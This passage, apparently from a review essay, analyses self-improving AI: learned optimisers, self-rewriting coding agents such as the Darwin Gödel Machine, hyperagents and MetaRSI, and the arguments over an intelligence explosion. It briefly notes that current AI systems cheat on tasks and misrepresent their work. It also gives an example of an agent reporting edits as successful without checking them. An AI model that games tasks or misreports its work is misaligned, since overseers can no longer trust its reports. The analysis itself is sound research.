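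The stacks in *Gradient Descent* have an even shorter horizon, because they adjust α based on its effect on the next loss. The paper cites evidence of this short-horizon bias in a related method, but also encouraging results from large sequence-to-sequence models.

Metz and colleagues later reduced the bias by switching to a method whose estimates reflect the whole run, but these estimates were noisier. For VeLO, they reduced it by completing every training run before scoring it, which took far more computation per score. They also scored only the final loss instead of the average over the run, and the resulting optimisers reached lower final losses. Some of these optimisers let the loss stall or even rise partway through training, so a mid-run test might have rejected them.

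The delay multiplies with each level. If training one network takes 10,000 steps, and training an optimiser takes 10,000 updates with one such run each, then each score for the system that trains the optimiser takes 100 million steps. Cutting every run to 300 steps reduces this to 3 million, but the higher levels then get no information about the last 97 per cent of a full run.

Even quick feedback can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes an optimiser trained to reduce the loss on training data. It reduced that loss faster than existing methods, but the networks it trained did poorly on new data. A second version, trained to reduce the loss on separate validation data, did not have this problem.

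The same difficulty arises when mutation rates evolve. Clune and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, let populations of self-copying computer programs evolve their own mutation rates. The rates settled well below those that produced the most adaptation in the long run. In a simplified environment where every route to higher fitness led steadily upwards, the evolved rates were close to the best ones. When the researchers added valleys, so that a lineage had to lose fitness before it could gain more, selection no longer produced the best rates.

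A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a population of 100 is split equally between a lineage with a low mutation rate and one with a high rate. Harmful mutations remove 1 per cent of the first lineage's offspring in each generation and 10 per cent of the second's. After 50 generations, the second lineage is less than a hundredth of the size of the first, which in a population of 100 means fewer than one individual. A combination of mutations that gave the second lineage 50 per cent more offspring would let it catch up within 16 generations, but it will probably have died out before finding one.

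This is consistent with the theorem of Lu and colleagues, because in their setting a higher rate does no harm before its benefits arrive. Keeping several lineages alive protects a higher level from bad luck during that delay, but may not protect it from a steady disadvantage.

### Designs for any number of levels

Two recent papers propose hierarchies that can grow without limit. In the framework of Mguni, each level's loss adds a penalty to the loss of the level below:

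Lₖ = E[Lₖ₋₁] + λₖE[L_virtual]

The penalty, weighted by λₖ, comes from synthetic tasks that the upper level generates by searching for ones that are difficult for the lower level. This could help with the shortage of evidence at higher levels, since people would no longer need to supply every family of tasks. Mguni suggests training the whole hierarchy by gradients, for example with truncated runs, which would bring back truncation bias. The paper lists an architecture, a mathematical formalisation and some illustrative applications as its contributions, but no comparison between stacks of different heights.

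*Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* defines layers of any order n but compares only ordinary layers with layers of order 1. The task was to separate two classes of points drawn from one or more simple data sets. With one data set, the ordinary layer classified 93.8 per cent of the points correctly. With eight mixed together, its accuracy fell to 51.7 per cent, little better than guessing. On the same mixture, a layer of order 1 reached 68.4 per cent, and another, built from the correct number of component layers, reached 80.8 per cent.

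An ordinary linear layer can only draw a straight boundary, which cannot separate eight overlapping data sets, so almost any more flexible model should do better. The order-1 layers also had several times as many parameters. An ordinary two-layer network of the same size would be a fairer comparison. By Miconi's test, these orders are not levels of learning, because they all process the same input in a single pass and store nothing for later.

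Some of the parameters added by this exponential growth are also redundant. In the paper's equations, each order multiplies its parameters by the same transformed input, σ(z), and the result is the same whichever multiplication comes first. If σ(z) has ten components, a third-order layer has 1,000 parameters for every weight in the plain layer, but only 220 independent combinations of them affect the output. A third-order layer with 10 million parameters is therefore no more expressive than a suitably designed one with 2.2 million.

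Very few studies measure more than two levels. Metz and colleagues' self-training population of 2021 has three, but they did not test it without one of them. Miconi did remove a level, but from a system whose tasks were designed to need all three. Only *Gradient Descent* and Lu and colleagues added levels one at a time to an otherwise similar system and went past the second. Their levels are a few numbers that update at every step, so they use hardly any extra computation and get feedback almost immediately. Neither study tests a level that has to learn from complete training runs, where a single score can take millions of steps.

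## Language-model agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

A language-model agent here is a language model together with its scaffold, the code that lets the model run commands, edit files and keep notes. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so most of these systems improve by changing the scaffold. In the optimiser experiments, a higher level could adjust a few numbers or train a small network. In these agents, the improver is a program, usually with instructions in English, and a language model can read and rewrite any line of it. Lenat blamed EURISKO's failed edits to its own control loop partly on its limited knowledge of programming. Language models encode far more of that knowledge, so many more of their edits produce a program that at least runs.

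Since 2023, researchers have made more and more of the improver editable. The gains from doing so have been quite uneven.

### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) in 2023. Its improver is a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve, and scores each new improver by how well it improves solutions to ordinary programming tasks. Average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The loop was the same for all three models, so the result depended on the quality of their proposed changes.

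The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of 2025 applies self-rewriting to complete coding agents. The original Gödel machine required a proof before every rewrite, whereas the DGM makes the change and then tests it. The search starts with one agent, which edits its own code to produce a variant. A program tests the variant on programming tasks and adds it to an archive, and any agent in the archive may become the next parent. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, but their chances fall as they produce more working children, so the search does not settle on one lineage too early. In 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

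The same agent solves the programming tasks and edits its own code, so getting better at programming should also make it better at improving itself. However, a hand-written procedure reads the test results and the agent's code, then writes an instruction about what to improve next. The agent can become better at carrying out these instructions, but it cannot change how the procedure writes them.

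### Good agents with poor descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a high-scoring agent does not always have good descendants. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore measures a parent's worth by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best member of its clade when the search ends.

Nobody can observe this number halfway through a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the tests that the agent and its descendants have taken so far and calculating the share they passed. In the invented example below, every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

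| | Agent's own passes | Passes of its three descendants | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 9, 8, 7 | 34 of 80 (42.5%) |
| Agent B | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | 38 of 80 (47.5%) |

A rule based on an agent's own score selects A, although A's descendants are getting worse, while a rule based on the pooled share selects B. Wang, Piękos and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing clade metaproductivity exactly would be enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In their experiments, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found better coding agents than the DGM and used less processor time.

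People produced this gain by replacing the rule for choosing parents, which the agents cannot edit, with a better one. The improver inside each agent was no more flexible than before. The DGM's fixed selection rule seems to have held the search back.

Like Schmidhuber's success-story test, the measure gives an agent credit for later changes that the agent made possible. Neither method separates good improvers from agents whose descendants were lucky.

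### Making the last instruction editable

The hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues remove the DGM's fixed instruction step. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program to improve it. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier agents and the number of iterations left, and it may change any of the code, including its own. The first version is deliberately simple. Its meta agent has one tool for running commands and one for editing files, and its task agent calls the language model once and returns the answer.

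In programming, the extra freedom made little difference. Both systems in the table ran for 80 iterations on Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks.

| System | 50 training tasks | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | 0.140 → 0.380 | 0.142 → 0.307 |
| Hyperagents | 0.140 → 0.340 | 0.084 → 0.267 |

The DGM finished slightly ahead on both. On the full benchmark, though, the hyperagents started lower and gained more (0.183, compared with 0.165 for the DGM), so it is reasonable to call the two systems comparable. The DGM's instruction step was written for coding agents, so there may have been little to gain from changing it.

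The instruction step seriously hurt the DGM's performance on other tasks. The DGM's median test score was 0.0 on predicting whether conferences accept papers and on designing reward functions for a simulated robot. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the step by hand for each task.

| System | Paper acceptance | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a step rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
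| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The hyperagents did far better than the original DGM, but their lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant on either task. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, because with five runs per method, a signed-rank test of the kind the researchers used can reach the usual threshold only if all five pairs differ in the same direction. The table supports the claim that an editable improver can do a job that a person would otherwise have to do for every new kind of task, but it is less clear that it does the job better.

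In the last row, which has no archive, every new agent replaced its parent, and most of the progress disappeared even though the improver could still edit itself. A system that can rewrite its improver can also damage it, and the archive lets the search return to an earlier version. Self-editing therefore worked only when combined with a selection process that the agents could not edit.

The zeros in the table also make progress look larger than it was. The first agent scored 0.0 on paper acceptance because its answers were in the wrong format. A coin toss would get about half of the accept-or-reject decisions right, so roughly 0.5 of the rise to 0.710 required only correctly formatted answers. A reviewing agent that other researchers had built by hand scored 0.630. On the robot task, a reward function that measured only the height of the robot's torso, the quantity being tested, scored 0.348.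 The best hyperagents beat these two baselines by 0.080 and 0.024 respectively.

On the robot task, the agents practised on reward functions for walking and then had to write one that made the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The hand-adapted DGM often wrote reward functions that trained the robot to stand tall, while the hyperagents nearly always wrote ones that trained it to jump, which is the better solution.

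### Moving an improver to a new kind of task

The best evidence that the improvers themselves got better is the transfer test described earlier, in which Zhang and colleagues gave frozen improvers 50 attempts to produce a grader for olympiad mathematics. The experienced hyperagents came from the runs on paper acceptance and robot rewards. The table gives the full results.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
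|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Both, from the hand-adapted DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.010 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the improver. The last row makes this result more convincing, because the hand-adapted DGM had done nearly as well on the earlier tasks, but its agents were no help on the new one. Their success had depended on instructions people had written for the earlier tasks.

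The code of the experienced hyperagents suggests why they did better. One had written a performance tracker that stores every generation's score and compares the average of the latest five with that of the five before. Another addition was a memory for conclusions and plans, where the agent recorded that its latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers, attributed this to an overcorrection in the version before it, and noted that it needed to combine the strengths of two older versions. Such records are useful in almost any long search, so the practice plausibly carried over to mathematics.

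The researchers transferred the agent from each run whose descendants had improved the most, giving less weight to improvements many generations later. This criterion is similar to clade metaproductivity. They chose the agent based on the earlier tasks, so the selection should not inflate the scores on grading. But the result describes the best improver from each run rather than a typical agent, and a system that has to pick its own improver may not always find the best one.

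### A head start or a better finish?

Part of the gain of 0.630 came from correcting the output format. Starting from a grader that already works gives a better idea of how much improvement is left once the format is correct. Zhang and colleagues combined an experienced improver with ProofAutoGrader, which other researchers had designed for this task, and ran the system for 200 iterations. The test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full set of problems, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, while the average error fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175.

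Still, the fresh improver could also have corrected the format, and it usually failed to do so in 50 attempts. The experienced improver was clearly better at getting started.

The advantage was much smaller in longer runs. When both kinds of hyperagent could keep editing their improvers for 200 iterations, the experienced ones reached 0.640 and the fresh ones 0.610, a difference that is not significant. The experienced agents had reached 0.630 after only 50 attempts with a frozen improver, so another 150 attempts with an improver that could change apparently added about 0.010. Higher scores were possible, because the system that started from ProofAutoGrader reached 0.700. In this experiment, experience gave the agents a head start, but there is no sign that the improver kept getting better.

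Each experienced hyperagent got its head start from an earlier run of 100 iterations on other tasks. If an iteration takes about the same compute on any task, an experienced agent needed up to 150 iterations in total, including the earlier run, to reach 0.630, while a fresh one reached 0.610 after 200. That is a modest saving for one new task. As in the break-even example, the earlier run would be much more worthwhile if the same improver were then used on ten new tasks.

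Zhang and colleagues write that their experiments show useful improvements that transfer at both levels, but do not establish self-accelerating progress.

### A second loop around automated research

Hyperagents put the improver and the thing it improves into one program. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) keeps two loops separate, which makes it easier to see what the second one adds. The first loop is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which a language model tunes the training of a small GPT model. The language model reads the training program and proposes a change to its settings, with a one-sentence reason. The program then trains the GPT model for 300 seconds, and the loop keeps the change if the GPT model predicts unseen text better than before. Each run has 30 attempts.

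The second loop ran after 10 attempts and again after 20, reading the first loop's code and the record of its attempts. In four calls, the same language model then listed search methods from neighbouring fields, chose one, specified how it should work, and wrote the Python code to build it into the first loop. If the new code failed to load, the system restored the old version. After every five attempts, a simpler component between the two loops could instruct the first loop to leave some settings alone and try others, but it could not alter the loop's code.

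The table shows how far each run reduced the prediction error, in bits per byte, from a starting value of about 1.10.

| Active parts | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loop | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| First loop and adviser | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| First loop, adviser and second loop | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| First loop and second loop | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.034 |

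On average, the second loop seems to make the gain five times as large. Nearly all of the difference comes from one setting, the batch size, which is the amount of data the network processes before each update. The original batch size suited a faster chip. On Qu and Lu's chip, halving or quartering it allowed more updates in 300 seconds, and the network learned much more.

The first loop missed this. It tried a larger batch, got a worse result, and then spent most of the run repeating two other changes, with up to 22 rejections in a row. The adviser detected that larger batches were failing and froze the batch size, which also ruled out smaller batches.

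The search found the smaller batch in two of the three runs with all the parts active. In one, the second loop had added tabu search, which stops a search from returning to places it has recently visited. In the other, it had added a method that forces the search to vary the settings in turn. The third run had a multi-armed bandit method, which treats each setting like an arm of a slot machine, and it gained little more than the first loop alone.

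The last row of the table complicates what otherwise looks like a good case for a second level. Two of the runs in that row also found the smaller batch, although their logs show that the system had not successfully applied the second loop's code. If the code had no effect, they were in practice runs of the first loop alone. Of the six runs with neither an adviser nor working new code, two found the smaller batch, compared with two of the three in which the new code worked. These are too few runs to conclude that the second loop made the discovery more likely. Qu and Lu say that reliable estimates would need at least ten runs per group.

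The second loop added little overhead. Each session took about three minutes and four calls to the language model, so two sessions added about six minutes to 150 minutes of training, or 4 per cent. One more attempt would have taken about as long, and would hardly have helped a loop that had already repeated itself 22 times. If the effect is real, the second loop was well worth the extra time and calls.

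The value of the new search methods also depends on whether they help with other problems. An engineer who knew the chip could have reduced the batch size straight away, and that discovery can be made only once. The experiments covered only one model size, one time limit and one kind of chip. Qu and Lu suggest applying the method to the second loop, which would add a third, but they leave this to future work.

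### MetaRSI, one level at a time

Tan, Sun and colleagues built a third level in MetaRSI, the system presented in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (September 2026). Three operators change an agent's training data, scaffold and weights. A scheduler orders the operators and can rewrite their instructions, and a fixed top agent revises the scheduler once after every round.

An example from Tan and colleagues shows why the order of the operators matters. Suppose an agent often edits a file and reports success without checking that the edit worked. The data operator can turn these failures into practice examples, and the scaffold operator can use them to write a reminder and a checking routine. The old examples then no longer reflect how the agent behaves, so the data operator must collect new ones before the weights operator can train the model. Once training has built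 the checking habit into the weights, the scaffold operator can delete the reminder, which would otherwise take up space in every later task.

They tested the system on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, with two sets of programming tasks and two sets of science and mathematics questions. Each method in the table had the same budget of tokens, computing time and test queries, and each figure is an average over five runs.

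| Method | Average gain in one round (points) |
|---|---|
| Data operator only | 2.8 |
| Weights operator only | 3.9 |
| Scaffold operator only | 6.6 |
| All three in random order | 4.5 |
| All three in an order fixed by people | 7.3 |
| All three under a fixed routing rule | 7.3 |
| All three under the scheduler | 10.9 |

Using all three operators in random order did worse than using the scaffold operator alone, so adding operators does not always help. The scheduler gained 3.6 points more than the best fixed arrangement, which makes its gain about 50% larger. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the choice of order. But the scheduler can also rewrite the operators' instructions, and the table has no results for a scheduler with only one of these abilities.

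To measure the effect of the top level, they took the system produced by the first round and improved it in two separate runs with the same budget. The original improver gained 4.9 points, and the version revised by the top agent gained 7.2. This is a cleaner test than most because a better starting point cannot explain the difference. They then continued both series up to the fifth round.

| | Without top-level updates | With top-level updates |
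|---|---|---|
| Gain in round 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in round 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total gain over five rounds | 20.7 | 26.2 |
| Rounds needed to gain 20 points | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Edits to operators' instructions that last into the next round | 38% | 68% |

Excluding the first round, which was the same for both, the gain was 9.8 points without the top level and 15.3 points with it, an increase of 56 per cent. In the first round, the scheduler had increased the gain by 49 per cent over a fixed order. On these figures, the third level of improvement helped about as much as the second, with no sign of the steep fall in returns that the simplest tower model predicts. We should not read much into the small difference between the two percentages, because they come from different rounds and different comparisons.

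The top-level updates made the rounds more productive but only slightly slowed the decline in gains from one round to the next. From round 2 to round 5, each round's gain was on average about 52 per cent of the previous round's without the updates, and about 58 per cent with them. If the gains kept shrinking at these rates, the totals would level off at about 21.5 points without the updates and 28.1 with them. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, k is well below 1 in both cases, so the process is far from sustaining itself.

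### Why the gains shrink

Part of the decline occurs because a system that already solves most of its tasks has fewer failures left to correct, so its gains in points must eventually shrink. Measuring the share of remaining failures that each round removes accounts for this.

Tan and colleagues also ran MetaRSI on six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They could not change these models' weights, so they used only the data and scaffold operators. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for work on a computer's command line.

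| Round | Average score before | Gain | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 7.3 | 37% |
| 2 | 87.3 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 3 | 90.1 | 1.2 | 12% |

If the gains shrank only because scores were nearing the ceiling, the share of remaining failures removed in each round (last column) would stay the same. A system that removed 37 per cent of them every time would have gained 4.6 points in the second round and 2.9 in the third, but the actual gains were much smaller. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the third-round gain is about one more task per model.

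The open-weight model provides a stronger test because it started with an average score of only 40. In the first round, MetaRSI removed 18 per cent of the model's failures. In the second, it removed 15 per cent with the top-level update and 10 per cent without it. By the fifth round, these figures had dropped to 4 per cent and just under 2 per cent. The model still failed about a third of its tasks even with the update, so a ceiling at 100 points can't account for such a steep decline.

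Tan and colleagues attribute this to the closed loop. Because the model plays every role in its own improvement, it can bring out and rearrange abilities it already has. But if it lacks a piece of knowledge, it cannot write correct lessons about it. Anything new has to come from outside, such as from a document, an expert or an experiment. Among the six leading models, those with the lowest initial scores generally sustained their gains best in the second round, which the researchers take as a sign that progress depends on how much room a model has left to improve.

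Alternatively, each round may correct the easiest failures first. An improver of constant quality would then remove a smaller share each time, because the remaining failures are harder. Both explanations fit the figures. The improver may also stop getting better, or its changes may begin to interfere with one another. One could test this by running each of the improvers from rounds 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a fresh copy of the original system. If the later improvers gained more from the same start, the improver would still be getting better, and the decline in the main experiment would have occurred because the remaining failures were harder. The comparison in the second round was a test of this kind, but it covered only one update.

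### What the top level costs

Tan and colleagues recorded the top agent's spending separately from the improvement budget and do not report the amount. The two series in the five-round experiment therefore had equal budgets for everything except the top level. Because the return to a level is defined for equal total resources, the 56 per cent is an upper estimate.

With the top agent's updates, the system gained 20 points in 2.5 rounds, and without them it needed 4. The top agent made two revisions in those 2.5 rounds, so its advantage would have disappeared only if each revision had used at least three-quarters of the budget for a round. This seems unlikely for an agent that rewrites some instructions after reading the record of a round the system would have run anyway. In metaTextGrad, the meta-optimiser itself used about half a per cent of the tokens.

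The larger uncertainty is that all these figures come from the developers, who designed the system, chose the comparisons and ran the tests. As precautions, they ensured that no level of the system had access to the evaluator or the final test tasks, and they used no stronger model to help with the improvements. But the strength of a baseline such as a fixed order or a routing rule still depends on how carefully it is built.

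The tasks were also the kind that suits such systems best. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 31 of them, including most of those tested on science, learn from results that a machine can check, such as software tests or an answer key. Their own experiments also rely on such results. In law or history, where judging quality takes an expert's time, a round of improvement would get much less feedback for the same money.

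MetaRSI's designers fixed its number of levels at three, whereas Metaⁿ, which Kim and colleagues presented in 2026, uses a convergence test to determine how many levels to add. Stopping rules of this kind can mislead, as MetaRSI's results also show. Without the top-level updates, MetaRSI was gaining at most 1.5 points a round by the fourth round, when its average score was about 60. A test with a 1.5-point threshold would have ended the search there, but the series with the updates went on to reach 66.

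## Whether self-referential learning leads to runaway improvement

MetaRSI's gains shrank from round to round. The argument that self-improvement could speed up instead is much older than any of these agents. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

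Yudkowsky developed the argument in blog posts in 2008 and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. That paper identifies the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is the extra thinking power a system gains by using its present thinking power to improve itself.

People use the word "explosion" in different ways. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for years of progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues also define self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. This is the most useful meaning of "runaway improvement",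 because improvement can run away without reaching infinity.

To get from self-reference to runaway improvement, the argument needs four premises:

1. A system can improve its own improver.
2. The better improver finds gains at least as large as the last ones, in no more time.
3. No fixed part of the process, such as computing power, experiments or evaluation, sets the pace.
4. The first three premises stay true for many rounds.

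Good argued for the first and took the others for granted.

### Is improving the improver special?

The first premise is already true in a modest sense, since experienced hyperagents had better improvers than fresh ones. In his 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion, the economist Robin Hanson did not deny that systems could get better at improving, but he doubted that this made them so different from other innovations. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another, telling investors that it would soon outgrow the rest of the economy. He compared it with the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who from the 1960s built computer tools partly so that his team could build better ones. The work produced the computer mouse, but the team did not take over the computer industry.

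Writing, science and computers have also improved the way people make improvements. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. He therefore takes the possibility of another great acceleration seriously, but expects it to spread across the economy and draw on many innovations.

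Yudkowsky replied that in all these cases human brains still did the improving, and the brains stayed much the same. If handling the computer takes 5 per cent of an engineer's working time, even a perfect mouse makes the engineer only about 5 per cent faster, so the next tool will not arrive much sooner. An AI system that can redesign its own thinking does not have this limit.

That is a good reason to expect a stronger loop, but someone still has to measure how strong it is. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent, and multiply the elasticities around the loop. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of the same ability needs half as much computation to train. Let Ȧ be the speed at which A improves, and C the capabilities of AI systems. Progress accelerates by itself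 if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the difficulty of making the next ones. The second measures the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make systems more capable and more capable systems find better algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 0.2 and the second is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The total is 0.8, so relative growth slows. If the 0.5 rises to 0.75, the total becomes 1.1 and relative growth speeds up. This total is the exponent p of the worked model, measured at one moment.

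In these terms, Engelbart's laboratory and a modern AI company have the same kind of feedback loop, but the loops differ in strength. The old disagreement continues in a milder form. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see AI-assisted research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

### Do later gains keep up?

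François Chollet, an AI researcher, disputed the second premise in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He pointed out that science is already a recursively self-improving system, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for making more. The resources devoted to science have grown exponentially, yet in his view science has progressed roughly linearly. He blamed friction that grows with the system, as easy discoveries run out, bigger groups find it harder to share their work, and newcomers need longer training before they can contribute.

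Some of this friction would affect AI researchers less, since a copy of a trained model needs no further training. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it, as chess ratings show. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But the laboratories' staff and computing power also grew exponentially, and Chollet's friction may well explain why so much extra effort brought only a steady rate of progress. If the researchers are AI systems, however, their number can grow with their own efficiency, because doubling that efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research.

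Whether that is enough depends on the return to research effort, r. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. Once AI does all the research, if r is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the workforce again.

In older industries the returns are much lower. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has needed ever more researchers in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Returns may be higher in AI software. According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and no bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would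 rise tenfold within about 1.5 years.

The result is quite sensitive to r. In the simplest version of the model, where twice as many AI researchers always do twice as much, the pace is proportional to A raised to the power 1 − 1/r. The table shows what this implies if efficiency initially triples every year.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency gain before the pace is tenfold | Years until then |
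|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1,000,000-fold | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1,000-fold | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 130-fold | 1.7 |

Some estimates put current progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly halve the times in the last column. The efficiency gains in the third column matter more. With an r of 1.2, software has to become a million times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast, and r has to stay above 1 throughout. If AI researchers duplicate one another's work, the required gain is even larger.

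Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that the returns on better brains could not have fallen very steeply during human evolution. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size within a few million years, with no sign that each increase took far more evolution than the last. This is evidence against the most pessimistic views of the returns on intelligence. But bigger brains did not speed up natural selection, so the example involves no feedback loop and can't be used to estimate r.

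### What sets the pace

Chollet also argued that if one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose that training a model needs two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that AI can improve only the second. If the costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both processes take one unit of effort at first, for a total of two. If AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total falls to 1.1 units, an overall efficiency gain of about 1.8 times. A further tenfold gain reduces the total to 1.01. However much AI improves the second process, the total never falls below one unit, so the overall gain never reaches a factor of two. The loop is strong at first and then fades, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with algorithms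 whose results are easy to check, such as those that make a model run faster, and least with new architectures, which take far more work to test. Some of the easier targets also have little room for improvement. For example, chip-level code that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

Computing power is the most discussed bottleneck because machine-learning research consists largely of experiments. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs for released models, and the rest went into experiments and other work. A million AI researchers with no additional chips would be unable to test most of their ideas. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training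 runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may not reveal what works at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers might find better ways to extrapolate.

Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help at all. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

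C = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. They cite evidence that algorithmic progress has so far helped large models more than small ones, although this could be because researchers were looking for methods that suit large models.

Training time is a harder limit to overcome. Chan and colleagues say the longest training runs take three months or more, and even a perfect researcher has to wait for them to finish. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, but it is unclear how much they can gain this way.

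People can also be the fixed part. Human review became the constraint at Anthropic as its AI model, Claude, wrote more of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as a case of Amdahl's law: when one step speeds up, the slower steps determine the total time. AI systems could review code too, but Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting work among current systems' weaknesses. A company that drops human review might therefore move faster but measure its progress less reliably.

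None of these bottlenecks has to last. Better AI can earn money, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the research loop, so several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration could sustain one together. Loops with invented strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would total 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. But factories and data centres take years to build, so an acceleration that depends on them would be slower than one that needs only software.

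### Petering out, exploding, or something in between

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a process that feeds back into itself should either level off quickly or grow explosively. Anything in between could last only if returns diminished by exactly the right amount, which he thought unlikely. The simplest equation for such a loop seems to support him, because it gives growth at a constant percentage rate only when its exponent is exactly 1.

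An exponent between 0 and 1 is also a middle course between petering out and runaway improvement. At 0.5, the loop in the worked model would make a system about 2,600 times as good in 100 units of time, though an economist may say that the process fizzles out because its relative growth rate falls.

Outside inputs also keep weak loops going. Let L be the strength of the loop through AI research, adjusted so that 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If the outside research effort grows at a steady rate, a constant L below 1 eventually multiplies the growth that this effort would produce on its own by

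1 / (1 − L)

This is the same factor as in the comparison with a nuclear pile, but here it applies every year. At L = 0.5 progress is twice as fast as without the loop, and at L = 0.9 it is ten times as fast. Any L below 1 settles at a steady rate, so no exact balance is needed. A loop can therefore greatly speed up AI research without running away. Yudkowsky's argument regains some force once AI does nearly all the research, because human effort then adds little and only the supply of chips and data keeps a weak loop going.

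Exponential growth can be too slow to feel like an explosion. A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but nobody expects it to make them rich quickly.

At the other extreme, growth can be explosive for practical purposes without reaching infinity. Ord considers a loop that adds the square of its present value in each round. In continuous time it would reach infinity, but in separate rounds a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which takes two years if each round lasts six months. Ord argues that once we account for the time each round takes, a strong loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but always finite.

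The fourth premise is easiest to doubt over a long run, because a loop's strength can change. It may rise above 1 as AI takes over more research tasks, then fall below 1 when the loop reaches a bottleneck or a ceiling. A growth spurt that ends after a millionfold improvement would have vastly different effects on people from one that ends after a tenfold improvement, even though both are temporary in the equations.

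### One strong loop is enough

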